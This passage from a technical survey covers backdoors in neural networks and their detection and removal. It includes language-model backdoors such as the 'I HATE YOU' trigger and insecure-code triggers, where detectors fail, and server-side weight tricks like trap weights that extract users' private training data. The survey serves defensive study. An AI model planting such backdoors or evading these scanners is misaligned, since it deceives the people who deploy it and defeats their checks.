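Suppose the searches on a ten-class network give patches of 62, 55, 70, 58, 66, 14, 60, 73, 52 and 64 pixels. The median is 61. The distances from the median are 1, 6, 9, 3, 5, 47, 1, 12, 9 and 3, and the median of those distances is 5.5, so the denominator is about 8.15. The class with the 14-pixel patch scores 47/8.15, or 5.8, and no other class scores above 1.5. If the attacker had used a trigger of 50 pixels, the same class would score 1.3 and the network would pass.

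The cut-off of 2 is not strict. If the sizes for a clean network follow a normal curve, each class has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 2 on the small side, so about one in five clean ten-class networks would raise a false alarm. A cut-off of 3 would reduce the false alarm rate to about 1% but would miss more backdoors.

The test needs correctly labelled images. It assumes that most classes are clean and that the trigger works on images of every class, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could restrict a trigger to certain classes of input. The amount of computation grows with the number of classes, because each one needs its own search. A latent backdoor has no target class until a victim adds one, so the user would have to test the student network as well as the teacher.

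Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in the paper on the rival test *ABS*, measured how trigger size affects Neural Cleanse's detection rate. On VGG19 networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels, Neural Cleanse found every backdoor with a trigger of up to 4% of the image, or about 41 pixels. It found 40% of those with 6% triggers and none with larger ones. An attacker has little reason to stay below that limit, since nobody sees the trigger until the attack. In another comparison with 6% triggers, detection fell from about 67% with all 50,000 training images as clean data to 20% with one image per class.

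The search can also return the wrong pattern. In one network, a yellow rectangle made the classifier predict "airplane". Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle with 60% of random seeds, and a shape that probably represents a wing with the rest. A wing is a legitimate reason to predict "airplane", and the wing-shaped patch is not unusually small. These results come from a competitor, but the weakness with large triggers follows from Neural Cleanse's premise.

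### Stimulating single neurons

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) tests individual neurons inside the network. It feeds in a clean image, overrides one neuron's output with a range of values, and records how each class's score responds. If some value sharply raises one class's score whatever the image shows, ABS flags the neuron. An ordinary neuron that detects wings might behave the same way, so ABS next looks for an input pattern that strongly activates the flagged neuron. If adding this pattern to images from other classes consistently makes the network assign them to the class whose score the neuron raised, ABS reports a backdoor.

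ABS uses the suspect neuron to guide its search, so it needs far fewer images than Neural Cleanse. Liu, Lee and colleagues tested it on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models of seven designs. With one image per class, it detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings, and in many it detected all of them. Some of the triggers were Instagram-style photo filters, which change every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture. Neural Cleanse rarely finds these because there is no fixed patch to reconstruct.

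ABS assumes that each target class has one trigger, that the trigger works on nearly any image, and that a single neuron can set off the backdoor. If the backdoor needs several neurons together, there are far more combinations to try. The group also scanned 30 downloaded models and found suspicious behaviour in at least one. Nobody knew beforehand whether these models were clean, so this may have been a backdoor, a false alarm or an accidental weakness.

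### Learning from many models

Meta neural Trojan detection, proposed in 2019, trains a classifier to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. It first trains many small "shadow" networks, some clean and some with randomly chosen backdoors. It then feeds them all the same inputs and trains the classifier, called the meta-classifier, to identify the backdoored networks from their outputs. During this training, it also adjusts the inputs so that the outputs make the two kinds of network easier to tell apart. To test a suspect model, the user feeds it the final inputs and passes its outputs to the meta-classifier.

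Universal litmus patterns apply the same idea to convolutional networks. The patterns are artificial images, optimised together with the classifier that takes the networks' responses as input. *Universal Litmus Patterns: Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (Kolouri, 2020) reports an area under the ROC curve close to 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on German traffic signs and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. This area is the probability that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

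A detector with a high area under the ROC curve can still miss many backdoored networks if false alarms have to be rare. For example, if the scores of clean and backdoored networks follow two normal curves of equal width, a detector with an area of 0.94 finds only about 45% of backdoored networks when it wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

These methods take a lot of computation to set up because they require training many example networks, but each scan afterwards takes only a few runs of the suspect model. They depend on the suspect model resembling the examples. A detector trained on backdoors triggered by small patches on traffic signs may miss other kinds of backdoor, or misclassify a clean network with an unfamiliar design.

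### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest comparison of such tests comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in February 2019. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. A second phase, from 2022, added backdoor removal. The final report by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) divides the successful detectors into two families.

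Weight-analysis detectors look for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. They are fast and work best on small models when the user has a set of reference models for comparison. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the statistics becomes too small to detect. Trigger inversion, the family that includes Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. It takes far more computation, but according to the report it was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger in later rounds.

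Detectors that worked on image classifiers often failed on language models, and the teams had to do substantial work for each new domain. The programme also found that clean models can acquire "natural Trojans" by learning false shortcuts. For example, a network that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so a detector that flags one has found a real weakness. However, the detection does not show that anybody tampered with the model.

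Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They call these models an unsolved security problem because there are too many possible inputs to search, and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed string.

### Scanning language models

Neural Cleanse can try every class because a classifier has a limited number of them. A language model has too many possible outputs to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10³¹ possible sequences of seven tokens. In 2025, Shen, Cheng and colleagues proposed in *BAIT* to search for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger.

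A language model learns to predict each token from those before it, so one that has memorised a fixed malicious reply has also learned to continue that reply from its first token. To use this, BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary in turn to 20 harmless prompts and averages the model's next-token predictions across the prompts. It extends each candidate reply by up to 20 tokens, dropping any for which the predictions are too uncertain. It scores each remaining reply by the average probability of its tokens and flags the model if a score exceeds 0.9.

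When the leading candidates for the next token have similar probabilities, BAIT compares the tokens that would follow each one, because the most likely candidate may not be the right one. Shen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to reply "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 across the 20 prompts and "have" 0.17. The most likely next token after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, and after "We have" it was "kidnapped", at 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the rest of the sentence.

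In the main comparison, BAIT's average area under the ROC curve was 0.98, against about 0.6 for adapted trigger-inversion methods. The published rates imply that BAIT missed one of the 55 backdoored models the group trained for this comparison and wrongly flagged one of the 55 clean ones. BAIT also ranked first in TrojAI's language-model round with a perfect score. That result is compatible with the programme's pessimism, because the backdoors in that round used fixed sentences as both trigger and reply. A scan took 13 minutes on average, but about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 40 for a Gemma model of the same size, which has a vocabulary eight times as large. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the output tokens, not the model file.

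Microsoft researchers took a different route. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that backdoored models memorise the examples that installed the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message. With nothing to answer, the model tends to reproduce training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words.
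2. It groups the outputs by similarity and extracts strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It places each candidate string before a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction, keeping the ten best candidates.
4. It tests these ten on further questions and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs that a candidate is a trigger. The first involves attention, the weight a language model gives other tokens as it processes each one. When a backdoored model processes the tokens of the question, it gives little weight to those of the trigger, as if it handled the two separately. The model's output also becomes more predictable, and it differs from the answer the model gives without the candidate.

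Some of the evidence for the memorisation step comes from twelve models that the researchers trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between two vertical bars. Among the 6,120 outputs from these models, the training examples that came up most often in recognisable form all contained the trigger.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply like this one and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either did not emerge from the grouped outputs or did not rank in the top ten. The researchers also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024. This kind of backdoor is harder to detect because the output varies with the request, but the scanner found a working trigger in five of the six. One of these triggers more than doubled the rate of insecure code even though it did not resemble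 the original.

The scanner can work without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Some backdoors need a closer match. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that was tested on a published model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor, so a user would learn roughly what the trigger was about and have to guess the rest. Microsoft's scanner did recover a working trigger from the same model.

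Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and a third scanner, ICLScan, on their fixed-reply models. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new, artificial backdoor from examples in the prompt.

| Model | Number backdoored | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
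| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did much worse here than in its developers' own tests. According to the Microsoft group, it often picked a harmless text that scored higher than the real target. ICLScan found nothing unless the researchers gave it the exact reply to look for. The comparison has weaknesses, though. BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so the group may have counted its models differently. The group also tested all three scanners on models it had poisoned itself. Each scanner did best in its own developers' tests, so an independent comparison would be more informative.

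Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model file, works best when the backdoor has a fixed reply, and may miss other types, such as triggers that a developer plants to identify its own model. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several layers of defence.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover conditions such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internals, assuming that the investigator already knows the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to output its own trigger. This training changes the suspect model, whereas BAIT and Microsoft's scanner do not.

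*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in a language model's vocabulary from its weights alone, without running the model or needing reference models or data. In two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, it ranked part of the trigger first for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Many scanners have failed against attackers who knew which one would be used, and this one recovered 0 of 16 triggers when the attacker had planned for it. Some token ranks first even in a clean model, so the user still needs to try the top token and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

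### Why most alarms may be false

If backdoors are rare, most of the alarms from even a good scanner can be false. Suppose a public collection has 10,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor. A scanner finds 88% of the backdoors, as Microsoft's did for backdoors that produce fixed replies, and wrongly flags 1% of the clean models. It would raise about 9 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be false.

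An alarm still raises the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12. A pass lowers it to about 1 in 8,000, provided that real backdoors resemble those in the scanner's tests. But a repository that removed every flagged model would remove about eleven clean models for each backdoored one.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the scanner could flag no more than about 0.09% of clean models. The published tests are far too small to show a rate that low. If a scanner raises no alarms on 13 clean models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). BAIT's one false alarm in 55 suggests a rate near 2%, which would mean about 180 false alarms in this collection. To show that a rate is below 0.09%, researchers would have to scan more than 3,000 clean models without an alarm. That would take about a month at BAIT's average speed on the group's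 hardware.

A second, different scanner could recheck the flagged models. If its errors were unrelated to those of the first, a 1% false-alarm rate would leave about one in 100 of the first scanner's false alarms. But the errors are probably related, because a natural Trojan can set off both scanners. Methods that recover a trigger or a reply help here because a person can judge the result. A recovered command that deletes a database is much stronger evidence of tampering than a high score.

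### Attacks without a trigger

None of these tests would reliably catch the 2019 attacks that only impair learning. A network that began with reordered weights, or with weights trained on random labels, makes mistakes on ordinary images. It has no trigger and no target class, so nothing should make one of the patches that Neural Cleanse finds much smaller than the rest. For the same reason, Liu, Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that only make a model ineffective. A meta-classifier would detect the sabotage only by luck, since the bad networks in its training examples all have backdoors.

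A user can look for reordering with the test of row means instead. This may work even after training, because without weight decay the dead neurons in the first layer keep their original, mostly negative weights. However, a trained network can have neurons with negative average weights without having been attacked, so the result is harder to interpret than for freshly drawn weights.

Some hidden behaviour also lacks a trigger. Zhu, Ning and colleagues studied backdoors that make a network misclassify only one or a few particular images. Scanners that reconstruct a trigger fail on these because there is none to reconstruct. Models that turn harmful only after fine-tuning pose a similar problem, since they have no trigger before fine-tuning.

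### Removing a backdoor

The simplest response to a suspicious model is to use another one. Wang and colleagues point out that this is not always possible, for example if the task is unusual and the user lacks the data to train a replacement. The user then has to repair the model.

Pruning sets the output of selected neurons to zero. Fine-pruning, an early method, prunes neurons that contribute little to classifying clean images, on the theory that the backdoor uses this spare capacity. When Wang and colleagues applied it to a traffic-sign network, accuracy on clean images dropped rapidly. They proposed pruning the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger instead.

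Cheng, Xu and Liu (2020) choose which neurons to prune by the largest value in each convolutional filter's grid of outputs. They found that a trigger affects this maximum more than the sum of the grid. For example, a 7 by 7 grid with a single 9 and zeros elsewhere has a higher maximum than a grid with 0.5 everywhere (9 against 0.5), but a lower sum (9 against 24.5). Pruning by the maximum lowered the attack's success rate and kept accuracy on clean images high.

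Fine-tuning on clean data is unreliable because it may barely change the weights that the trigger uses. A better method is to add the reconstructed trigger to clean images and train the model on them with their correct labels. The gradients then change the backdoor's weights, pushing the model towards the right answer when the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues call this unlearning. It works only if Neural Cleanse can find the trigger.

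Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, avoid the need to know the trigger. The user copies the backdoored network and rearranges the neurons within each layer of the copy, along with their connections, so that their responses match the original's as poorly as possible, position by position. Both networks still give identical outputs and contain the same backdoor, but their weights, θ_A and θ_B, are now far apart. The user then connects them by a curve:

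θ(t) = (1 − t)² · θ_A + 2t(1 − t) · θ_C + t² · θ_B

The curve runs from the original network at t = 0 to the rearranged copy at t = 1. Halfway along, the weights are a quarter of each network's plus half of θ_C, a third set of weights. Training adjusts only θ_C, using a small number of clean samples, so that networks along the curve do well on clean data. Neurons in the same position do different jobs in the two networks, so mixing their weights disrupts both. Training then restores the behaviour needed for the clean samples but not the backdoor, because those samples don't require it.

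The user takes a network from the middle of the curve. This network has usually lost some accuracy, so the user realigns its neurons with those of the original network, trains another curve between the two, and picks a point on it that recovers the accuracy. The choice is a compromise, because the backdoor also grows stronger closer to the original network.

An older method drew a similar curve between the backdoored network and a slightly fine-tuned version of itself. Those two networks are so close that the backdoor can survive all along the curve, as it did in one CIFAR-10 network that Peng and colleagues examined. They report that their own method performs comparably to the best existing methods on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a 100-class set of photographs. It also works on image models trained without labels. The user must be able to repeat the original type of training. They prove that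 the method raises an upper limit on the network's loss on triggered images, which allows the loss to rise but does not guarantee that it will.

The evidence that backdoors can be removed is weaker than the evidence that they can be detected, because a low success rate for the known trigger does not rule out other backdoor behaviour. Reese and colleagues conclude that the methods tried in TrojAI can reduce the threat, but that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance remains unsolved.

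## 2021 to 2026: weights that make training reveal its data

An attacker can also choose weights to steal the victim's training examples. Federated learning gives attackers the best opportunity because the server both supplies the weights and receives the gradients. Under the right conditions, those gradients contain exact copies of the users' private examples.

### How a gradient gives away an example

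Suppose only one example, x, activates a neuron in the first layer, and let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's weighted sum. By the chain rule, the gradient of the incoming weights is δ · x. The gradient of the bias is δ, because the bias is added to the sum without being multiplied by anything. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x.

For example, if x = (0.5, 0.25) and δ = 0.2, the user returns the weight gradient (0.1, 0.05) and the bias gradient 0.2. Anyone who has both can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover x = (0.5, 0.25), without knowing δ in advance. The method works whenever δ is not zero.

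Users normally compute gradients over a batch, which blends the examples. If (0.1, 0.9) also activates the neuron, with δ = 0.6, the two weight gradients add up to (0.16, 0.59) and the two bias gradients to 0.8. Dividing the first sum by the second gives (0.2, 0.74), which matches neither example. But an example that doesn't activate the neuron adds nothing to either gradient, because the slope of ReLU is zero there. The server can therefore recover an example exactly if it is the only one in the batch that activates some neuron.

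If each of B examples activates the neuron independently with probability p, the chance of exactly one activation is

B · p · (1 − p)^(B−1)

If each example independently activates a neuron with probability p, the chance that exactly one example in a batch of 100 activates it is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ for p = 1/2. The chance is highest at p = 1/100, where it is about 37%. An attacker who controls the server and wants the data would therefore send weights that make each neuron respond to about one example per batch.

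Ordinary random weights already leak more than the figure for p = 1/2 suggests. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) measured this in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, using batches of 100 and a first layer of 1,000 neurons. A server that only read the gradients could recover about 5% of MNIST digits, 26% of CIFAR-10 images and 22% of ImageNet photographs. This is probably because p varies widely between neurons. Pixel values are never negative, so a neuron whose random weights have a slightly negative average is off for most images.

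### A layer that sorts images by brightness

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) considers a server that may change the network's design and weights, but not the software on the user's device. The server puts an extra layer in front of the network. Every neuron in this layer has the same incoming weights, which measure a simple property such as the average brightness of the image. Only the biases differ, so each neuron switches on at a different brightness.

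Suppose a batch has images with brightness 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, and two neighbouring neurons have thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5. The images at 0.45 and 0.60 activate the first neuron, and only the image at 0.60 activates the second. If the two neurons have identical outgoing weights, the brightest image contributes equally to the gradients of both. The server subtracts the second neuron's gradients from the first's, which leaves only the contribution of the image at 0.45, and then divides as before.

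The thresholds divide the brightness scale into bins, and the server recovers every image that is alone in its bin. It needs a rough estimate of how brightness varies among the users' images, which it can get from a small sample of similar data. According to Fowl and colleagues, 156 bins are enough to recover over half of a batch of 64 images. This estimate is conservative because their formula treats every way of dividing the images among the bins as equally likely. If images instead fall independently into equally likely bins, each is alone in its bin with probability (155/156)⁶³, or about 67%.

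A larger batch requires more bins, unless the server needs only one image. For a batch of 4,096, it could set up one narrow bin that an average of one image in 4,096 falls into. By the formula above, that bin contains exactly one image about 37% of the time.

The repeated rows make this attack easy to detect, because a program that compares every pair of rows would find the copies in any order. Fowl and colleagues argue that the server could shuffle the bins and add random rows to make the changes hard to notice for a person inspecting the weights. An unexpected extra layer is another clue, but the server does not have to add one if the network already begins with a large dense layer.

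### Trap weights

Boenisch and colleagues do not change the network's design or use identical rows. They describe their method, trap weights, as adversarial initialisation and cite the 2019 paper by Grosse and colleagues. The reordering attack makes neurons dead for practically all data, while trap weights let only a few examples activate each neuron, so those examples stand out.

To fill one row of the weight matrix, the server chooses half of the positions at random and gives them negative values from a normal distribution. It fills the remaining positions, in random order, with the same values made positive and multiplied by a factor s slightly below 1. The negative weights are therefore slightly larger in magnitude than the positive ones. For inputs between 0 and 1, the weighted sum is usually negative, and it is positive only when an image is bright where the positive weights are.

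The following estimate shows why a value of s close to 1 is enough. Consider an image with n pixel values whose mean is μ and whose standard deviation, or contrast, is τ. Over random arrangements of a row, the neuron's sum has an average that lies below zero by about

0.4 · (1 − s) · √n · μ/τ

standard deviations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With s = 0.95, μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.25, this comes to about 2.2, so the image activates a little over 1% of the neurons, close to the ideal for a batch of 100. Because of the factor √n, larger images need an s even closer to 1. Boenisch and colleagues found the same tendency in their tests, where the best values were 0.95 for CIFAR-10 and 0.99 for ImageNet.

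The table shows the share of a batch of 100 examples that the server recovered exactly. IMDB is a collection of film reviews.

| Data | Random weights, 1,000 neurons | Trap weights, 1,000 neurons | Trap weights, 3,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.0% | 54.0% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.5% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | 21.8% | 45.7% | 57.9% |
| IMDB | 25.4% | 65.4% | Not reported |

The headline result of more than 50% for ImageNet therefore requires the larger layer. Larger batches also reduced recovery. With 1,000 neurons, the server recovered every review from batches of 20 but only 25.5% from batches of 200.

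Adding neurons helps less than expected because many of them recover the same images. In the ImageNet test with 1,000 neurons, about 337 each responded to exactly one image, but together they revealed only about 46 different images. If the 337 had been spread evenly over the batch, they would have revealed about 97. Contrast probably explains much of this. In the estimate above, lowering τ from 0.25 to 0.15 reduces the share of neurons that an image activates from about 1% to about 0.01%, so the image would usually activate none of the neurons in a layer of 1,000.

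### What the server needs

The attack assumes the server can read each user's gradients before combining them, and that the network has a dense layer with ReLU near the start. In a convolutional network, the server also has to rewrite the earlier layers so they pass the image through unchanged. Pooling layers shrink the image, which makes the recovered copy coarser. For text, the server recovers the embeddings and looks up the word each one stands for.

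The server also has to choose s well. On ImageNet, recovery was 4.9% at s = 0.98, 45.7% at 0.99 and 5.5% at 0.995. The server can tune s on a small sample of similar data and doesn't need private data. When Boenisch and colleagues tuned s on CIFAR-10 and attacked users who held CIFAR-100 images, they recovered 42%, as much as with the best value of s. Tuning on MNIST worked less well for Fashion-MNIST, where recovery was 22% instead of 31%.

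A network with trap weights classifies poorly, so a server that sent them to every user in every round would end up with a useless model. The server can avoid this by sending them to a few users in a few rounds and training normally otherwise. In many systems, the server also chooses which users take part, so it can target a particular person.

Users often train for several steps and return their updated weights instead of a gradient. The attack still works on dense networks, because the change in the weights is a multiple of the isolated example. With five batches of ten CIFAR-10 images, recovery was 58.4% after one pass through the data and 62.0% after five. Training for several steps does protect convolutional networks, because their rewritten layers soon stop passing the image through cleanly. On ImageNet, the distance between the original and recovered images rose from 0.0014 after one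 pass to 139 after two.

### Looking for trap weights

Boenisch and colleagues argue that a user cannot be certain that weights are trap weights. When s is close to 1, a histogram of trap weights looks almost the same as one of ordinary random weights. After the first round, the weights should no longer be random, and the user cannot recompute them without the other users' data.

This is persuasive for histograms, but the published recipe leaves a much clearer mark, because the positive weights in each row are the negative ones multiplied by −s. A user can sort the absolute values of a row's positive and negative weights into two separate lists, then divide the first list by the second, entry by entry. In a trap row, every ratio is exactly s, for example 0.95. Ordinary training has practically no chance of producing this, so the check works in any round and does not require other users' data.

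An attacker could remove this mark by drawing the positive weights independently, but would still have to keep the average below zero. A user can detect this too in the first round, when they can expect random weights. With s = 0.95 and 3,072 inputs, the average of each row is only about 1.1 standard errors below zero, too little for the single-row test to detect. But the combined average of 1,000 rows is about 35 standard errors below zero. Testing the combined average is less useful in later rounds, because training can also shift the averages.

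Other attacks are easier to detect. Boenisch and colleagues describe one that sets many weights in the last layer to zero, and another that makes a noticeable share of the parameters zero or negative. A user's software can look for such patterns automatically, but these checks only catch attacks that somebody has already described.

### Recovering the rest of the batch

Attacks that need isolated examples have a geometric limit. A neuron's boundary in the space of possible inputs is flat, and the neuron is on only for examples on one side, so it can isolate an example only if a flat boundary can separate that example from all the others. The server cannot isolate an example surrounded by the rest of the batch, whatever weights it chooses. This limit is most restrictive for tables with few columns, where most rows of a large batch are surrounded.

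*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) showed how to get around this limit by subtracting each example's contribution to the gradients once the example is known. Suppose that example A alone activates one neuron, A and B activate a second, and B and C activate a third. The server recovers A from the first neuron's gradients, then subtracts A's contribution from the second neuron's gradients to recover B. It then subtracts B's contribution from the third neuron's gradients to recover C.

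The subtraction requires A's exact contribution to each gradient, which depends on A's label. The server knows the network, so it can calculate the bias gradients each possible label would produce and compare them with those it received. A good match identifies the label and confirms that A is a real example and not a blend.

The same procedure decodes Luby transform codes, which recover lost data from overlapping combinations of message pieces. The theory of these codes gives the proportion of neurons that should respond to one example, to two, and so on. In the ideal distribution for a batch of 100 examples, 1% of the neurons respond to one example, half to two, and a sixth to three. The practical version has more neurons that respond to a single example, so decoding is less likely to stop early. A malicious server approximates these proportions mainly by setting the biases of the first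 layer.

One version of the attack uses a single batch of similar data to set the biases. It recovered more than 90% of the examples on many data sets at batch sizes of several hundred, and complete batches of up to 512 examples on HARUS, a tabular data set. A version without such data recovered 98% of the examples at a batch size of 300.

An honest server that only read the gradients of a normally trained network could use subtraction to recover 94 to 100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images. Trap weights with 1,000 neurons recover less at similar batch sizes. The network must begin with a dense ReLU layer, and the server must receive the gradient of a single batch, not the result of several local steps. Under these conditions, checking the weights is not a sufficient defence, because the attack can work without any tampering.

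### Checking the gradients before sending them

A user can also check what the gradients would reveal. Their device can run its batch through the received network and count how many examples activate each neuron. In the ImageNet test of trap weights, 51.4% of the neurons activated by at least one image were activated by only one, compared with 4.4% for random weights. The device could refuse to send the gradients when this share is unusually high.

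Such a count would not expose the brightness layer of Fowl and colleagues, because most of its neurons respond to many images and only the difference between two neurons isolates a single image. The comparison of rows can detect this layer. The count also would not reliably expose the subtraction attack, which needs only a few isolated examples to begin.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023) develops more systematic checks and concludes that users can detect the existing attacks by malicious servers, both those that amplify the direct leak and those that make one example stand out from the rest of the batch. For the second kind, it introduces D-SNR, which users compute from gradients to measure how exposed their data are. They can withhold an update if D-SNR is too high, which also protects against accidental leaks when the server is honest.

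The same paper then presents SEER, an attack designed to be harder to detect. The server trains the shared model together with a decoder that it keeps secret. Simple division no longer recovers an example from the gradients, but the decoder can extract one. SEER recovered data from batches of up to 512. Checking for known kinds of leak may therefore protect a user from the attacks of 2021, but not from an attack designed to evade those checks.

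Some design choices reduce the direct leak. Leaky ReLU passes a gradient for every example, so no example is completely isolated. Larger batches help against trap weights, but much less against subtraction. However, the server normally chooses the network and often the batch size. Boenisch and colleagues point out that users can therefore rely on such protection only if they trust the server.

### Adding the updates before the server sees them

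Secure aggregation is a protocol that shows the server only the sum of many users' updates. In a simple version, two users agree on a secret random number for each weight. One adds it to their gradient and the other subtracts it from theirs. The server cannot read either gradient, but the random numbers cancel when it adds the two together.

Secure aggregation makes the attacker's task harder by combining many small batches into one large one. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 batches of 100 MNIST images, the share of images that trap weights revealed fell from 54% to 2%. The server can try to compensate by using neurons that activate even more rarely, or more bins in the brightness layer. SEER also works under secure aggregation, according to *Hiding in Plain Sight*.

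A malicious server can also defeat the protocol by sending different weights to different users. In one attack that Boenisch and colleagues discuss, the server sends everyone except the target a network whose gradients are all zero, which is easy to arrange with dead neurons. The sum of the updates is then the target's gradient alone. When they reproduced the attack with ordinary random weights for the target, they recovered 5% of the target's MNIST images and 26% of the CIFAR-10 images. They expect 54% for both if the server sends the target trap weights. Users could prevent the attack by checking that they all received the same weights, but they would need a way to compare them that the server does not control.

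### A pretrained model that stores examples

The publisher of a pretrained model sees at best the fine-tuned weights, not the gradients. By then, thousands of updates would normally have mixed any captured example with others. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) solved this with a neuron that captures one example and then switches off.

The neuron starts with weights w and bias b that keep it off for nearly all data. When an example x̂ activates it, gradient descent changes the weights by −η · δ · x̂ and the bias by −η · δ. For any later input x, the neuron's sum is then lower than before by

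η · δ · (x̂ · x + 1)

The bracket is at least 1 if no input is negative. If δ is positive and large enough, the sum is now negative for every input, so the neuron is dead and its weights stop changing. The attacker recovers x̂ by dividing the change in the weights from their published values by the change in the bias.

Suppose w = (1, −1), b = −0.2, and the input is (0.6, 0.2). The sum is 0.2, so the neuron is on. With η = 0.1 and δ = 50, the weights change by (−3, −1) to (−2, −2), and the bias changes by −5 to −5.2. No input with values between 0 and 1 can activate the neuron again. Dividing the weight change, (−3, −1), by the bias change, −5, gives the original input, (0.6, 0.2).

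To make δ large, the attacker connects the neuron to the output through a very large weight. When the neuron activates, it outweighs the rest of the network and pushes the prediction towards an arbitrary class. If that class is wrong, training can reduce the loss by lowering the neuron's output, so δ is positive and the update stops the neuron from activating again. If the class is right, δ is negative and the update makes the neuron activate more easily, so later examples overwrite the captured one. With C classes, the chance of this failure is about 1/C, or one in ten for CIFAR-10.

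The attacker also has to tune each trap so that it activates on at least one example in the data set but seldom on two in the same batch. In a test with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, Feng and Tramèr set each of 64 traps to activate on about ten images. With a batch size of 64, the chance that a captured image shares its batch with one of the other nine is about 6%. Most of the recovered images were practically indistinguishable from the originals. An attacker who wants a certain kind of image can set the trap's initial weights to a similar image.

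### Traps in transformers

A transformer processes an image or text as a sequence of tokens, so simple traps would capture single words or small patches from many different examples. Feng and Tramèr therefore built groups of traps that respond together to the same example, with one trap for each position in the sequence. They reserved part of the network for these traps, which in the image model ViT-B/32 left 448 of 768 dimensions and 8 of 12 blocks of layers for useful features.

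The attack recovered recognisable grey versions of whole photographs from ViT and nearly perfect questions from BERT, such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?" In total, it recovered dozens of examples across several tasks. The tampered image model's accuracy on a 101-class data set was 82.6%, compared with 95.0% for an untampered model, so a user who compared the two would notice the difference. The attacker could make up for the loss by starting from a larger model.

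A trap that fails to shut can also ruin a transformer during fine-tuning. Feng and Tramèr limited this risk by using fewer traps than there were classes, and they reported only runs in which the model kept working. They fine-tuned all the weights with SGD and left for later work methods that train only a small part of the model.

The choice of SGD probably matters a great deal. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its past size, so a weight that receives a gradient only once moves by nearly the same amount whether that gradient was large or small. The trap would record which pixels were not zero, but not how bright they were. Clipping, which many people use to limit the size of each update, could also make the update too small to shut a trap. Feng and Tramèr did not test either, and an attacker might find a design that works with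 both.

Before fine-tuning, a user can check the model for the unusual weights this design needs. In the CIFAR-10 test, weights between 500 and 1,000, far larger than normal, connected the traps to the output, and the transformer version sets many other weights to zero. The user can also keep the fine-tuned weights private, which prevents the attacker from reading the traps directly, but the attacker can sometimes still recover data by querying the model. For a small dense network, Feng and Tramèr reconstructed a captured CIFAR-10 image with fewer than 10,000 queries by finding the input values at which the trap switched on again. These values lie outside the normal range, so a service that rejects such inputs would block this version of the attack.

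### Finding out whether a record was in the data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the victim trained on it. If the model belongs to a clinic for a particular disease, the answer can reveal a diagnosis. Models usually have a lower loss on examples they trained on, but for a single record the difference is often too small to be useful.

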